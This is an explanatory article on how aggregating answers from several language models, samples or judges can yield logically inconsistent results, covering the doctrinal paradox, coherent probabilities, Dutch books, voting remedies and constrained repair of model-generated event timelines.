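# Logical coherence checks for answers combined from several models, samples or debaters

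## How consistent sources can give inconsistent combined answers

Logical coherence checks test whether a set of answers can all be true together or, when the answers are probabilities, whether a single probability distribution could produce them. They matter because many AI systems put a question to several sources and merge the replies. The sources may be different language models, repeated runs of one model, or debaters who argue before a judge. Merging often makes individual answers more accurate, but the merged answers can contradict each other even when every source was consistent.

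Suppose three models each answer three questions about tomorrow's weather, and an operator takes the majority answer to each question.

| | Warm? | Rainy? | Warm and rainy? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | yes | no | no |
| Model 2 | no | yes | no |
| Model 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model's row is consistent, but the majority row accepts "warm" and "rainy" while rejecting "warm and rainy". This happens because a different pair of models forms the majority in each column: models 1 and 3 on warmth, models 2 and 3 on rain, and models 1 and 2 on the combination. No model gave all three of the majority's answers. In *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory*, Grandi (2018) uses three ballots with exactly this pattern to introduce a general definition of such paradoxes. Legal scholars also know the pattern from courts with three judges.

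A *hard constraint* is a relation that the true answers must satisfy (Grandi's term is "integrity constraint"). In the weather case, the third answer must be yes exactly when both of the others are. Another hard constraint is that if A came before B and B before C, then A came before C. The *feasible set* contains all combinations of answers that satisfy the hard constraints. Three yes/no questions allow eight combinations, of which four are feasible in the weather case. The majority row is not one of those four.

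*Repair* means replacing answers outside the feasible set with answers inside it, usually the nearest ones by some distance. If distance is the number of changed answers, the weather example has no unique repair, because flipping any one of the three majority answers restores consistency. These repairs can differ in accuracy. If tomorrow turns out warm and dry, two of the three majority answers are right. Flipping the answer on rain makes all three right, while flipping the answer on "warm and rainy" leaves only one right.

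### Combination rules

A *combination rule* is the procedure that turns several sources' answers into one. Majority vote takes the answer that more than half of the sources gave. Plurality vote takes the most common answer, which can fall short of half when there are more than two possible answers.

*Self-consistency voting* takes a vote among one model's answers to the same question. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, had a model write out its reasoning many times for each problem and kept the most frequent final answer. With 40 samples, the accuracy of Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, rose from 56.5% to 74.4%. The "consistent" answer is the most frequent one for a single question, so the method does not check whether answers to different questions are consistent with each other.

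Wang and colleagues call this a majority vote, but their formula is a plurality count, which picks the most common answer even if it has less than half the votes. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, the correct answer can therefore win even if the model gives it only 30% of the time, as long as the wrong answers are spread over many values. A yes/no question has only one wrong answer, so a correct answer given 30% of the time will tend to lose, and taking more samples makes that more likely.

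The usual rules for combining probabilities are the mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). To take their geometric mean, one multiplies the odds from all n sources, takes the n-th root and converts the result back to a probability. Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026), in *Every pooling rule has its world*, work through an example with reports of 0.3 and 0.8. The odds are 0.43 and 4, their product is 1.71, its square root is 1.31, and the combined probability is 0.57, compared with a mean of 0.55. The two rules differ more near the extremes. For reports of 0.5 and 0.99, the mean is 0.745, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 0.91.

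Tammet and colleagues show that the correct rule for combining the two numbers depends on what they mean. Averaging is correct when the sources describe alternative cases and only one case applies. The geometric mean of odds is exact when, for instance, both reports repeat the same evidence. If the reports instead rest on independent evidence and both started from even odds, the correct rule is to multiply the odds without taking a root, which gives 0.63 for the same pair.

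Practical considerations often decide how a system combines answers. The system in *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (2026) takes the median of five samples because outliers hardly move it. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) compares the mean of five trials with the mean of their log-odds, which is equivalent to the geometric mean of their odds. If four trials give 0.95 and the fifth crashes and is recorded as 0.5, the plain mean drops by about nine percentage points and the log-odds version by only about four.

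A language model can also do the merging. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) had a model read all the individual forecasts and combine them into one. This was substantially less accurate than taking the simple mean, because the model gave outliers too much weight. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and the combined answer is the verdict of a judge, who may be a person or another model.

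These procedures all normally handle one question at a time. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines a combination rule as a function that turns several forecasts of one subquestion into a single number. But the benchmark it uses, ForecastBench, deliberately includes linked subquestions, such as whether two cities will both have rain tomorrow and whether only the first will. The definition doesn't include these links, so whether the combined answers are consistent with them depends on the arithmetic of the particular rule.

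### Coherent probabilities

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if at least one probability distribution could produce it. The weather example shows what this requires. Let A be "warm" and B be "rainy", and write 1 for true and 0 for false. There are four possible worlds, each a list of truth values for A, B and "A and B":

- warm and rainy: (1, 1, 1)
- warm and dry: (1, 0, 0)
- cold and rainy: (0, 1, 0)
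- cold and dry: (0, 0, 0)

A probability distribution gives each world a weight of at least 0, and the weights add up to 1. The probability of A is the total weight of the worlds where A is true, and likewise for B and for "A and B". The coherent forecasts are therefore exactly the mixtures (weighted averages) of these four vectors. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) credit this characterization to the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*.

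The three stated probabilities also determine the weights. The warm and rainy world must have weight P(A and B). The warm and dry world gets what is left of A, which is P(A) − P(A and B), and the cold and rainy world gets P(B) − P(A and B). The cold and dry world takes the remainder, 1 − P(A) − P(B) + P(A and B). Since no weight can be negative, four inequalities follow:

- P(A and B) ≥ 0
- P(A and B) ≤ P(A)
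- P(A and B) ≤ P(B)
- P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) ≤ 1

Any three numbers that satisfy all four inequalities are coherent. Hess and Levine (2024), in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, use the same weather example and draw the set of coherent triples as a solid with four corners, one per world, and four faces, one per inequality.

Coherent sources can still produce a forecast outside this solid. Suppose three models state the following probabilities:

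| | A | B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Model 2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Model 3 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Median | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Each model satisfies all four inequalities, and so does the mean. The median violates the last one because 0.8 + 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5, which would give a cold, dry day a probability of −0.5.

### Dutch books and arbitrage profit

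Betting gives a second way to detect the same fault. Each stated probability can serve as the price of a ticket that pays $1 if the event happens, and a bettor can buy or sell tickets at those prices. Using the median forecast above, the bettor sells a ticket on A and a ticket on B for $0.80 each and buys a ticket on "A and B" for $0.10, which brings in $1.50 overall. If neither event happens, the bettor owes nothing. If only one happens, the bettor owes $1. If both happen, the bettor owes $2 but collects $1. The bettor therefore keeps at least $0.50 whatever happens.

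Such a set of bets is a *Dutch book*: bets at someone's stated probabilities that make that person lose whatever happens. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) states de Finetti's theorem that probabilities for a finite collection of events are coherent if and only if no Dutch book can be made against them. An incoherent forecast allows a Dutch book because a flat plane separates it from the solid of coherent forecasts. The plane's coefficients give the size and direction of the bet on each event. In the example, the plane is P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B) = 1, and its coefficients are the bets above.

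The term "coherent" comes from de Finetti's 1937 work, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments*. Philosophers still dispute whether exposure to a sure loss makes a person irrational, since anyone can decline to bet. That dispute matters little for testing AI systems, because nobody trades with the model and the hypothetical loss is used to measure how inconsistent its answers are.

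*Arbitrage profit* measures incoherence by the gain a bettor can guarantee against a set of stated probabilities. Studies define it differently. Andrews and Sarkar divide the guaranteed profit by the total stake and use a linear program to find the best bets. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, use a hypothetical market whose payoffs follow a logarithmic formula. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to an event and 0.6 to its negation, the arbitrage profit is 0.05 by the stake-based definition and about 0.01 by the logarithmic one, so figures from the two studies are not comparable.

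Both studies run *consistency checks*, which measure how far the answers to logically related questions violate the relation between those questions, without needing the correct answers. In one example from Paleka and colleagues, a model gives both the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the same presidential election. We can tell years before the vote that at least one of these numbers is wrong, but not which one.

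### Accuracy, calibration and agreement

Measuring accuracy requires knowing the outcomes. The standard measure for probabilities is the *Brier score*, the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes coded 0 or 1, so lower scores are better. In an example from Predd and colleagues, a forecaster gives 0.6 to event E and 0.9 to event F, and only F happens. The squared differences are (0 − 0.6)² = 0.36 and (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, so the Brier score is 0.185. (Predd and colleagues add the squares instead of averaging them, which gives 0.37.) Forecasters minimize their expected score by stating the probability they believe. For example, a forecaster who believes 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 for stating 0.6 and 0.2425 for stating 0.65.

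A forecaster can be coherent and still useless. Paleka and colleagues note that a forecaster who answers 50% to every yes/no question and to its negation always passes the negation check. That forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.25 whatever happens. Andrews and Sarkar give a more extreme example, a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. No bettor can make a Dutch book against that forecast, however many questions it covers.

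An incoherent forecast can also be more accurate than a coherent one. If it rains, a model that gave 0.9 to rain and 0.2 to no rain has a Brier score of 0.025, while the coherent 50% answers score 0.25 (lower is better). Predd and colleagues proved that for every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast scores better whatever happens, but most coherent forecasts don't have this advantage over it.

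A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Peng and colleagues measure calibration by sorting forecasts into ten bins and comparing the average forecast in each bin with the share of events that occurred. Like accuracy, calibration can only be measured once outcomes are known. It also pools unrelated questions, so errors can cancel. If a model gives each side of a two-party race a 60% chance of winning, exactly one of those two events will happen, a rate of 50%. But other events in the same bin may happen more than 60% of the time and bring the bin's average back to about 60%. The model then looks calibrated even though its forecasts for the race are incoherent, because they add up to 120%.

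Self-consistency voting relies on agreement between sources on a single question, which is different from coherence. Ten models could agree perfectly and all be incoherent, for example if each gave 60% to both parties. The three weather models are each consistent but split on every question. The kind of contradiction that opened this section requires some disagreement, because if consistent sources give identical answers to every question, a vote, mean or median only repeats those answers.

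The gains from combining also come from disagreement. In *LLM-SoccerArena* (2026), seven models forecast 104 soccer matches, and their probabilities had an average pairwise correlation of 0.943. Averaging those probabilities improved the Brier score by only 0.0047 over the average individual model. *ForecastGym* (2026) reports final Brier scores of 0.219 for the mean of four models, 0.215 for the median, and 0.217 for the best single model. Peng and colleagues gained more from combining by learning the weights from past forecasts. In 11 of 16 comparison groups, they found a pair of weaker models that matched or beat the strongest individual model.

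## Majority votes on linked yes/no questions: the three-judge court

The standard example of consistent voters with an inconsistent majority is a lawsuit over a contract. The law makes the defendant liable if there was a valid contract and the defendant broke it, and not otherwise. Three judges vote on all three questions:

| | Valid contract? | Broken contract? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
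| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | no | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

The pattern is the same as in the weather table, but here one of the answers determines who pays. The questions about validity and breach are the *premises*, and liability is the *conclusion*. The defendant pays if the court votes on the premises and then applies the law, but not if it votes directly on liability.

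The American legal theorists Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager described the problem in 1986 with a criminal appeal. The defendant claims that the police coerced a confession and that the jury was improperly selected, and either fault would overturn the conviction. One judge accepts only the first claim, another accepts only the second, and the third rejects both. Two of the three would therefore overturn the conviction, even though a majority rejects each claim. *The Doctrinal Paradox, the Discursive Dilemma, and Logical Aggregation Theory* (Mongin, 2012) dates the name *doctrinal paradox* to 1992 and the contract case to 1993. Kornhauser and Sager invented that case because the real cases they studied were too intricate to be striking.

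Others had noticed the problem much earlier. Liu and Xia (2021), in *The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox*, mention the French mathematician Poisson in 1837 and an article by Vacca in an Italian journal of legal philosophy in 1921 (Grandi gives 1922). In 1952 the French scholar Georges Guilbaud saw that the problem could arise with any logically connected questions. Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010), in *A General Method for Deciding about Logically Constrained Issues*, quote his conclusion that "the rule of the majority may very well lead to a forbidden arrangement".

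The philosopher Philip Pettit renamed the problem the *discursive dilemma* in 2001. Many writers use this name interchangeably with "doctrinal paradox", but Mongin distinguishes them. In his usage, the doctrinal paradox occurs when voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion give different results, while the discursive dilemma is a contradiction within the set of propositions that the majority accepts. Mongin also points out that the judges might decide separately, leaving a fourth judge to combine their recorded opinions as well as possible. An operator merging answers from several language models is in a similar position.

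### List and Pettit's theorem

In 2002 Christian List and Pettit proved that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They considered every combination rule that meets four conditions:

- *Universality*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of consistent individual judgments.
- *Collective rationality*: the result is consistent and complete, so for each proposition the group accepts either it or its negation.
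- *Anonymity*: the result stays the same if the judges swap their votes.
- *Systematicity*: the result for each proposition depends only on the votes on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.

No rule meets all four when the questions include two premises and their conjunction, as the court table shows. Anonymity and systematicity mean that only the number of votes matters, so propositions with equally many votes must get the same result. "The contract was valid", "the defendant broke it" and "the defendant is not liable" each have two votes, so the court must accept all three or none. Accepting all three is a contradiction. If the court accepts none, completeness requires it to accept their negations, which also contradict each other: there was no valid contract, the defendant broke nothing, and the defendant is liable.

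The argument extends to panels of any size. With five judges, suppose two accept both premises, one accepts only validity, one accepts only breach, and one rejects both. The same three propositions then have three votes each. With an even number of judges, an equal split on a single premise is enough, because the premise and its negation have equal votes and the court must accept exactly one.

Systematicity is the easiest condition to question, because a court might reasonably require more votes to find liability than to find that a contract exists. Mongin finds a weaker condition, *independence*, easier to defend. Under independence, the result for each proposition still depends only on the votes on that proposition, but each proposition can have a different rule.

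This extra freedom gains little in the court case. If all the judges agree that the defendant broke the contract, their votes on liability are identical to their votes on validity, so the rules for those two questions must be the same. The same reasoning applies to breach, which leaves one rule for all three questions. According to *Classification aggregation* (2026), the only consistent rules that also respect unanimous votes are *oligarchies*. In an oligarchy, a fixed group of judges decides, and the answer to any question is yes only if every member of the group votes yes. If the group has only one member, that judge is a dictator. If the group is the whole court, the votes in the table give no valid contract, no breach and no liability. This result is consistent, but it rejects both premises even though each is accepted by two of the three judges.

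Allowing a few contradictions doesn't add many more voting rules to choose from. *Classification aggregation* describes later theorems showing that, roughly, a rule that rarely produces a contradiction on random votes must closely resemble one that never does. The bounds in early theorems depended on the number of voters, but Filmus and colleagues removed that dependence in 2020.

### When majority voting is safe

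For some linked questions, majority votes are always consistent as long as each voter is consistent. Suppose a panel votes on whether inflation will exceed 2%, 3% and 4%. If a majority said it will exceed 4% and a majority said it won't exceed 3%, at least one voter would have to be in both majorities, because each contains more than half the panel, and that voter would have contradicted themselves.

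Grandi proves that, for an odd number of voters, majority voting on each question is always consistent exactly when every *minimal contradictory set* has at most two members. The propositions in such a set can't all be true together, but the rest can be if any one is removed. "Above 4%" and "not above 3%" form a set of two. In the court case, "valid", "broken" and "not liable" form a set of three. Grandi credits an equivalent result to Nehring and Puppe (2007).

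The overlap argument proves that a majority of consistent voters never accepts both members of an inconsistent pair. For a minimal inconsistent set of three or more, Grandi constructs a contradiction from three voters. Each voter rejects a different member of the set and accepts all the others, which is consistent because the set is minimal. Every member then gets at least two of the three votes, so the majority accepts the whole set. The court table is an example.

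Many ordinary questions fail the condition. If exactly one of three candidates will win an election, "A won't win", "B won't win" and "C won't win" form a minimal contradictory set, since any two can be true together but not all three. When three models each predict a different winner, two of the three reject each candidate, so the majority answer is "won't win" for all of them. Transitivity in rankings also produces minimal contradictory sets of three, which is how Condorcet's cycle arises.

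Majority votes on a scoring rubric can conflict too. Grandi describes the Ostrogorski paradox, in which voters support a party if they agree with it on most of three issues. The same problem can arise when graders pass an answer if it meets at least two of three criteria. Suppose two of five graders think the answer meets all three criteria, and the other three each think it meets only one, a different one for each grader. Each criterion then gets three votes out of five, but only two graders pass the answer.

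### Requiring more than a majority

The panel can avoid contradictions by raising the threshold for accepting a proposition to more than (k − 1)/k of the voters, where k is the number of propositions in the largest minimal contradictory set. Suppose the panel accepted all k members of such a set. Fewer than 1/k of the voters would have rejected each member, so fewer than 100% (k × 1/k) would have rejected at least one. Some voter must then have accepted all k, which no consistent voter can do. For k = 2 the threshold is an ordinary majority, and for the court case, where k = 3, it is more than two thirds.

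The drawback is that the panel leaves questions undecided. In the court table, no proposition or negation has more than two votes out of three, so the court decides nothing. A larger panel can also accept both premises without accepting the conclusion. Suppose seven of ten judges accept validity and seven accept breach, but only four accept both. Both premises pass the two-thirds threshold, but liability has four votes and "not liable" has six, so neither passes. The court can add whatever follows logically from the propositions it has accepted without contradicting itself, but it would then hold the defendant liable against the votes of six of the ten judges.

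### How often the contradiction occurs

Suppose three judges each toss a coin to decide each of the two premises. Each judge can give four combinations of answers, so the court has 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 equally likely outcomes. A majority accepts each premise while a majority rejects liability only if one judge accepts both premises, another accepts only validity and the third accepts only breach. The judges can fill these roles in six ways, so the probability is 6/64, or about 9%.

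The probability of a contradiction rises with the size of the panel, from about 15% for five judges to about 20% for nine, and approaches 25% for very large panels. In a large panel, each premise wins a majority with probability one half, so both premises win majorities with probability one quarter. But only about a quarter of the judges accept both premises themselves, so a majority almost certainly rejects liability.

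Coin tosses are a poor model of judges who examine evidence. Liu and Xia use *smoothed analysis*, which combines a worst case with random noise. An adversary chooses each judge's probabilities from a given set, and the judges then vote independently according to those probabilities. The probability of a contradiction turns out to have only four possible patterns as the number of judges n grows:

- It is zero.
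- It shrinks exponentially.
- It shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.
- It stays above some fixed positive level.

The 1/√n pattern requires a conclusion that merely restates one premise or its negation, so it can't occur in the court case. Which of the other patterns applies depends on the probabilities available to the adversary. In one of Liu and Xia's examples, each judge accepts both premises with a probability of 64% or 70%, and the other three combinations are equally likely. Clear majorities then accept both premises and the conclusion, and contradictions become exponentially rare as the number of judges grows. In another example, each judge either decides each premise by a coin toss or has a 32% chance of accepting both premises, a 32% chance of accepting only the first and a 32% chance of accepting only the second. A judge of the second kind accepts each premise with probability 64% but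 liability with probability only 32%, so contradictions persist however many judges there are.

More judges can therefore make the problem worse, even if every judge is better than chance. Suppose the defendant is liable and each judge independently gets each premise right 65% of the time. In a large panel, about 65% of the judges accept each premise but only about 42% (0.65 × 0.65) accept both, so a contradiction is almost certain. If the judges get each premise right 80% of the time, about 64% accept both and the contradiction disappears. Accuracy on each premise must exceed about 71%, the square root of one half, for a majority of a large panel to accept both.

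### Four remedies and their costs

Kornhauser and Sager, quoted by Camps and colleagues, wrote, "We have no clear understanding of how a court should proceed". Four remedies guarantee that any answer they produce is consistent, and the court table shows what is lost with each.

| Procedure | Result in the court table | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on premises only | valid, broken, liable | overrules two judges on liability |
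| Vote on conclusion only | not liable | gives no majority reason |
| Vote on whole packages | three-way tie | ignores partial agreement |
| Fewest disagreements | three-way tie | depends on which questions the panel asks |

*Premise-based voting* decides liability from the majority answers on validity and breach. *Conclusion-based voting* counts only the votes on liability. The resulting verdict has no reason that a majority accepts, because one of the two judges who reject liability denies that there was a contract and the other denies that the defendant broke it.

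When the two procedures disagree, premise-based voting finds the defendant liable and conclusion-based voting doesn't. The reverse can't happen, because any judge who accepts liability also accepts both premises, so a majority for liability is also a majority for each premise.

Which voting method is more accurate depends on whether the defendant is liable. If three judges each independently get each premise right 65% of the time, premise-based voting reaches the correct verdict on a liable defendant 52% of the time, and conclusion-based voting 38%. When only one premise is true, so the defendant is not liable, conclusion-based voting is right 87% of the time and premise-based voting 80%. The better choice for a small panel therefore depends on how often defendants are liable and which mistake is worse. In a very large panel of such judges, premise-based voting almost always gets the verdict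 right, while conclusion-based voting almost always clears a liable defendant.

*Package voting* treats each judge's full set of answers as one ballot and picks the most common set. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, call this the global plurality rule. The winning set is always consistent because a judge with consistent answers submitted it. In the court table, each judge submits a different set, so picking a winner requires a tie-break.

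*Distance-based voting* compares every feasible package with the judges' individual answers and picks the one with the fewest disagreements. The package "yes, yes, yes" has no disagreements with judge 1 and two each with judges 2 and 3, for a total of four. "No, yes, no" and "yes, no, no" also total four, while "no, no, no" totals five. The rule therefore excludes "no, no, no", which no judge submitted, but leaves the other three tied.

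Its result also depends on how many questions the panel asks about the same thing. Suppose the court adds the question "must the defendant pay damages?", which has the same answer as liability. The package in which the defendant is liable now has six disagreements, while the two packages in which exactly one premise fails have five each. This breaks the tie over liability, although the judges have given no new information.

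Camps and colleagues propose a different way to stay close to the original votes. Their method starts with the share of judges who accept each proposition and each negation. It then gives each proposition at least as much support as the least supported of the propositions that together imply it. In the court table, validity and breach each have two thirds, so liability rises from one third to two thirds. But "valid" and "not liable" together imply "not broken", so "not broken" also rises to two thirds, and by the same reasoning so does "not valid". Every proposition then has the same support as its negation, so the method leaves all three questions undecided. When the original majorities are consistent, the method keeps their decisions.

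### Panels of language models

Suppose nine models read the same contract file and answer the three questions. Here are two possible sets of votes:

| Valid, broken, liable | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 4 models | 2 models |
| yes, no, no | 3 models | 4 models |
| no, yes, no | 2 models | 3 models |

Both panels produce the contradiction. In panel A, seven models accept validity, six accept breach and four accept liability. In panel B, the numbers are six, five and two. The defendant is liable in both panels under premise-based voting and in neither under conclusion-based voting.

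Distance-based voting gives the two panels different verdicts. In panel A, "yes, yes, yes" has 10 disagreements and the next best package has 12, so the defendant is liable. In panel B, "yes, no, no" has 10 disagreements and "yes, yes, yes" has 14, so the defendant is not liable. The rule reverses the weakest of the three majorities, which is on liability in panel A and on breach in panel B. Package voting and the method of Camps and colleagues give the same results here.

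Premise-based voting suits systems that already split a task into separate checks, but it relies on the majority being right about each premise. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had GPT-OSS-120B judge yes/no rubric items for coding tasks nine times each. On 80.2% of the items, most runs were right, and a vote of seven runs was correct 99.6% of the time. On the other 19.8%, single runs were right only 10.5% of the time, and a vote of all nine was never right, which follows from using those same nine runs to group the items. If the majority is wrong on one in five premises and premises are independent, about 36% of conclusions with two premises rest on at least one that the majority got wrong.

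Package voting stops working well as the number of questions grows. *Multi-Agent Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) estimates that two voters agree with a probability of about one divided by the number of possible answers, plus a small correction for shared evidence. This assumes that the answers are spread evenly, so the estimate is too low for models that know something about the subject. But even fairly good models rarely agree on a long package. If samples independently get each of ten unrelated premises right 70% of the time, two samples agree on a given premise with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58, and on all ten with probability 0.58¹⁰, or about 0.4%. In at least 84% of cases, nine samples would give nine different packages, and package voting would have to choose among them arbitrarily. A separate majority vote on each premise would be right about 90% of the time. Distance-based voting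 can also use this partial agreement, which package voting ignores.

A related problem appears when models must agree on an exact location. In *Reasoning Jury* (2026), panels of models looked for faulty steps in written reasoning. When a majority had to flag the same step, 86–93% of the steps they flagged were faulty, but the panels found only 38–63% of the faults. Accepting every step flagged by at least one model recovered most of the benefit of using a panel. Letting the models deliberate did better than this in four of the six panels and worse in the other two.

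No experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have measured how often the doctrinal paradox occurs in panels of language models. Formulas that assume independent judges can't supply that rate, because models tend to make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested nine models from seven families on judging whether one statement supports another. It estimates that the nine votes carried about as much information as 2.0 to 2.5 independent votes, and the panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member.

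Shared mistakes can make a panel more consistent without making it more accurate, because models that all get the same premise wrong don't produce the contradiction. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, even though 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one model.

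## Event timelines and rankings voted on pair by pair

An order of events amounts to a set of linked yes/no answers, one for each pair. Suppose an operator asks a model seven times to put events A, B and C in order. Three samples give A-B-C, two give B-C-A and two give C-A-B.

| | A before B | B before C | C before A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-B-C (3 samples) | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| B-C-A (2 samples) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
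| C-A-B (2 samples) | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Votes in favor, out of 7 | 5 | 5 | 4 |

Each sample is consistent, but the majority votes put A before B, B before C and C before A, which no single order can satisfy. This pattern is called *Condorcet's cycle*, after the French mathematician who described it in 1785.

One way to choose a consistent order is Kemeny's rule, which picks the order that agrees with the most pairwise votes. It is distance-based voting applied to orders. Of the 21 votes here, A-B-C agrees with 13: the five for A before B, the five for B before C and the three for A before C. B-C-A and C-A-B each agree with 11, and the three orders that no sample gave agree with 10, 10 and 8. The rule therefore chooses A-B-C, which overturns the 4–3 vote for C before A, the narrowest of the three majorities.

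Cycles are fairly rare with three events. If three samples each pick one of the six orders at random, a cycle appears in 12 of the 216 possible outcomes, or 5.6%, and the rate approaches about 9% as the number of samples grows. Longer lists allow more contradictions. Ten events form 45 pairs, and the answers on those pairs have about 35 trillion possible combinations, of which only 3.6 million give a consistent order.

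### GPT-4o's event timelines

In *Beyond Pairwise*, Eirew, Bar and Dagan (2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to work out the order of events in news texts. They gave the model a document with the events marked and asked it to describe the timeline in ordinary prose. The model then labeled every pair of events "before", "after", "equal" or "vague", where "vague" means the order can't be determined from the text. Two of their four datasets also use the labels "includes" and "is included".

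They ran this prompt five times on each document. For each pair, a run's label becomes a *one-hot vector*, a list with a 1 for the chosen label and 0 for the others. Averaging the five vectors gives the share of runs that chose each label. If four runs answered "before" and one answered "vague", the shares are 0.8 and 0.2.

Plain voting takes the most common label for each pair separately. Eirew and colleagues instead choose all the labels together by solving an *integer linear program*, an optimization problem in which the variables are whole numbers and the objective and constraints are weighted sums. The formulation comes from *Joint Reasoning for Temporal and Causal Relations* (Ning, Feng and colleagues, 2019).

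Let d(i,j,r) be the share of runs that gave label r to events i and j. Let y(i,j,r) be 1 if the final timeline uses that label and 0 if it doesn't. The program maximizes the sum of d(i,j,r) × y(i,j,r) over all pairs and labels, subject to three kinds of constraint:

- *One label per pair*: for each pair, the values of y(i,j,r) add up to 1.
- *Symmetry*: y(i,j,r) = y(j,i,r′), where r′ is the reverse of r. If A is before B, then B is after A.
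- *Transitivity*: y(i,j,r₁) + y(j,k,r₂) − Σ y(i,k,r₃) ≤ 1, where the sum runs over every label r₃ that is compatible with r₁ and r₂.

In the seven-sample example, plain voting sets "A before B" and "B before C" to 1 and "A before C" to 0. The first two labels allow only "before" for A and C, so the left side of the transitivity constraint is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2, which exceeds the limit. The best solution that satisfies every constraint is again A-B-C.

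The constraints on "vague" are less obvious. If A is before B and the order of B and C is vague, A can't be after C. Otherwise C would come before A and therefore before B, and the order of B and C would not be vague. This rule depends on what a reader can infer from the text as well as on how time works.

With five runs, there is often a tie over which link in a cycle to overturn. A consistent run can support at most two of the three links in a cycle, so five runs give the links at most ten votes in total. Each link needs three votes for a majority, so at least two links must have exactly three. Overturning either one overrules the same number of votes, and only the other events in the document can break the tie.

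### Accuracy and contradictions after the repair

Eirew and colleagues measured accuracy with the *F1 score*, which combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are correct) and recall (the share of the true relations that the model found). A perfect score is 100. Correctly labeling a relation "vague" earns no credit.

| Dataset | One run | Vote of five | Constrained | Gain over vote |
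|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATRES | 58.4 | 58.0 | 63.0 | 5.0 |
| TB-Dense | 39.1 | 39.3 | 42.8 | 3.5 |
| NT-6 | 52.2 | 55.6 | 58.4 | 2.8 |
| OmniTemp | 68.5 | 72.4 | 74.5 | 2.1 |

The constraints helped on all four datasets, and they helped most on MATRES, where voting had not helped at all. MATRES and TB-Dense have labels only for pairs of events in the same or neighboring sentences, while NT-6 and OmniTemp cover every pair of the selected events. The exact gains are uncertain because Eirew and colleagues tested voting and the constrained method only once each, and the scores of single runs had standard deviations of 0.7 to 2.8 points.

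They also counted violations of transitivity in OmniTemp. Asking GPT-4o about each pair separately produced an average of 29 per document. A single run that labeled all the pairs together produced 7, and voting over five such runs produced 9. Voting made the labels more accurate but slightly less consistent, though it can't have caused all nine violations, since single runs already contained some. The constrained method removed all the violations and took about four seconds longer per document than voting, which took 350 seconds.

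The same repair gave mixed results on a model that Eirew and colleagues had trained on labeled examples. Its F1 score rose by 2.0 points on OmniTemp and by less than one point on TB-Dense and NT-6, but fell from 80.6 to 79.2 on MATRES. This may be because MATRES doesn't score distant pairs, so changing a correct nearby label to fit several distant ones can only lower the score. But GPT-4o gained most on MATRES, so this can't be the whole explanation.

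The reference answers can contradict each other, as the model's can, because a majority vote on each pair of events doesn't guarantee a consistent timeline. In OmniTemp, three annotators labeled each pair, and the majority label became the correct answer, or "vague" if all three disagreed.

Ning and colleagues show with an example how constraints can correct an error. A news report says that the US aviation regulator "announced" on Friday that it would close control towers. The next sentence says that before Friday's "announcement", the regulator "said" it might keep some open. A system that looks only at "announced" and "said" will probably put them in the order of the text. But "announced" and "announcement" refer to the same event, and "said" came before it, so transitivity puts "said" first. Adding transitivity to their system raised its F1 score on TB-Dense from 46.3 to 48.2. Precision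 rose by 3.8 points and recall fell by 1.9.

A repair can also enforce a rule that isn't always true. Ning and colleagues required every cause to come before its effect. Labeling causes and times together under this rule raised the accuracy of their causal labels from 70.5% to 77.3%, but 8.1% of the causal links in their data broke the rule. In one sentence, a television host "prepares" to "host" her first show. The preparation comes first, but the annotators treated the show as its cause.

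### The same repair on clinical notes

An earlier study applied a similar integer linear program, but accuracy fell. Kougia, Sedova and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing zero-shot temporal relation extraction on clinical notes using temporal consistency*, tested five language models on hospital discharge summaries. For each pair of events they asked five yes/no questions, one for each possible relation, so a model could accept several incompatible relations or none. They then used the program to repair the answers that Meta's 2023 model Llama 2 70B gave under two kinds of prompt.

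| | All five questions in one prompt | One question at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs with exactly one label | 72% | 31% |
| Triples that satisfied transitivity | 82% | 60% |
| Precision before and after repair | 0.366 → 0.366 | 0.549 → 0.549 |
| Recall before and after repair | 0.371 → 0.366 | 0.710 → 0.549 |
| F1 before and after repair | 0.367 → 0.366 | 0.615 → 0.549 |

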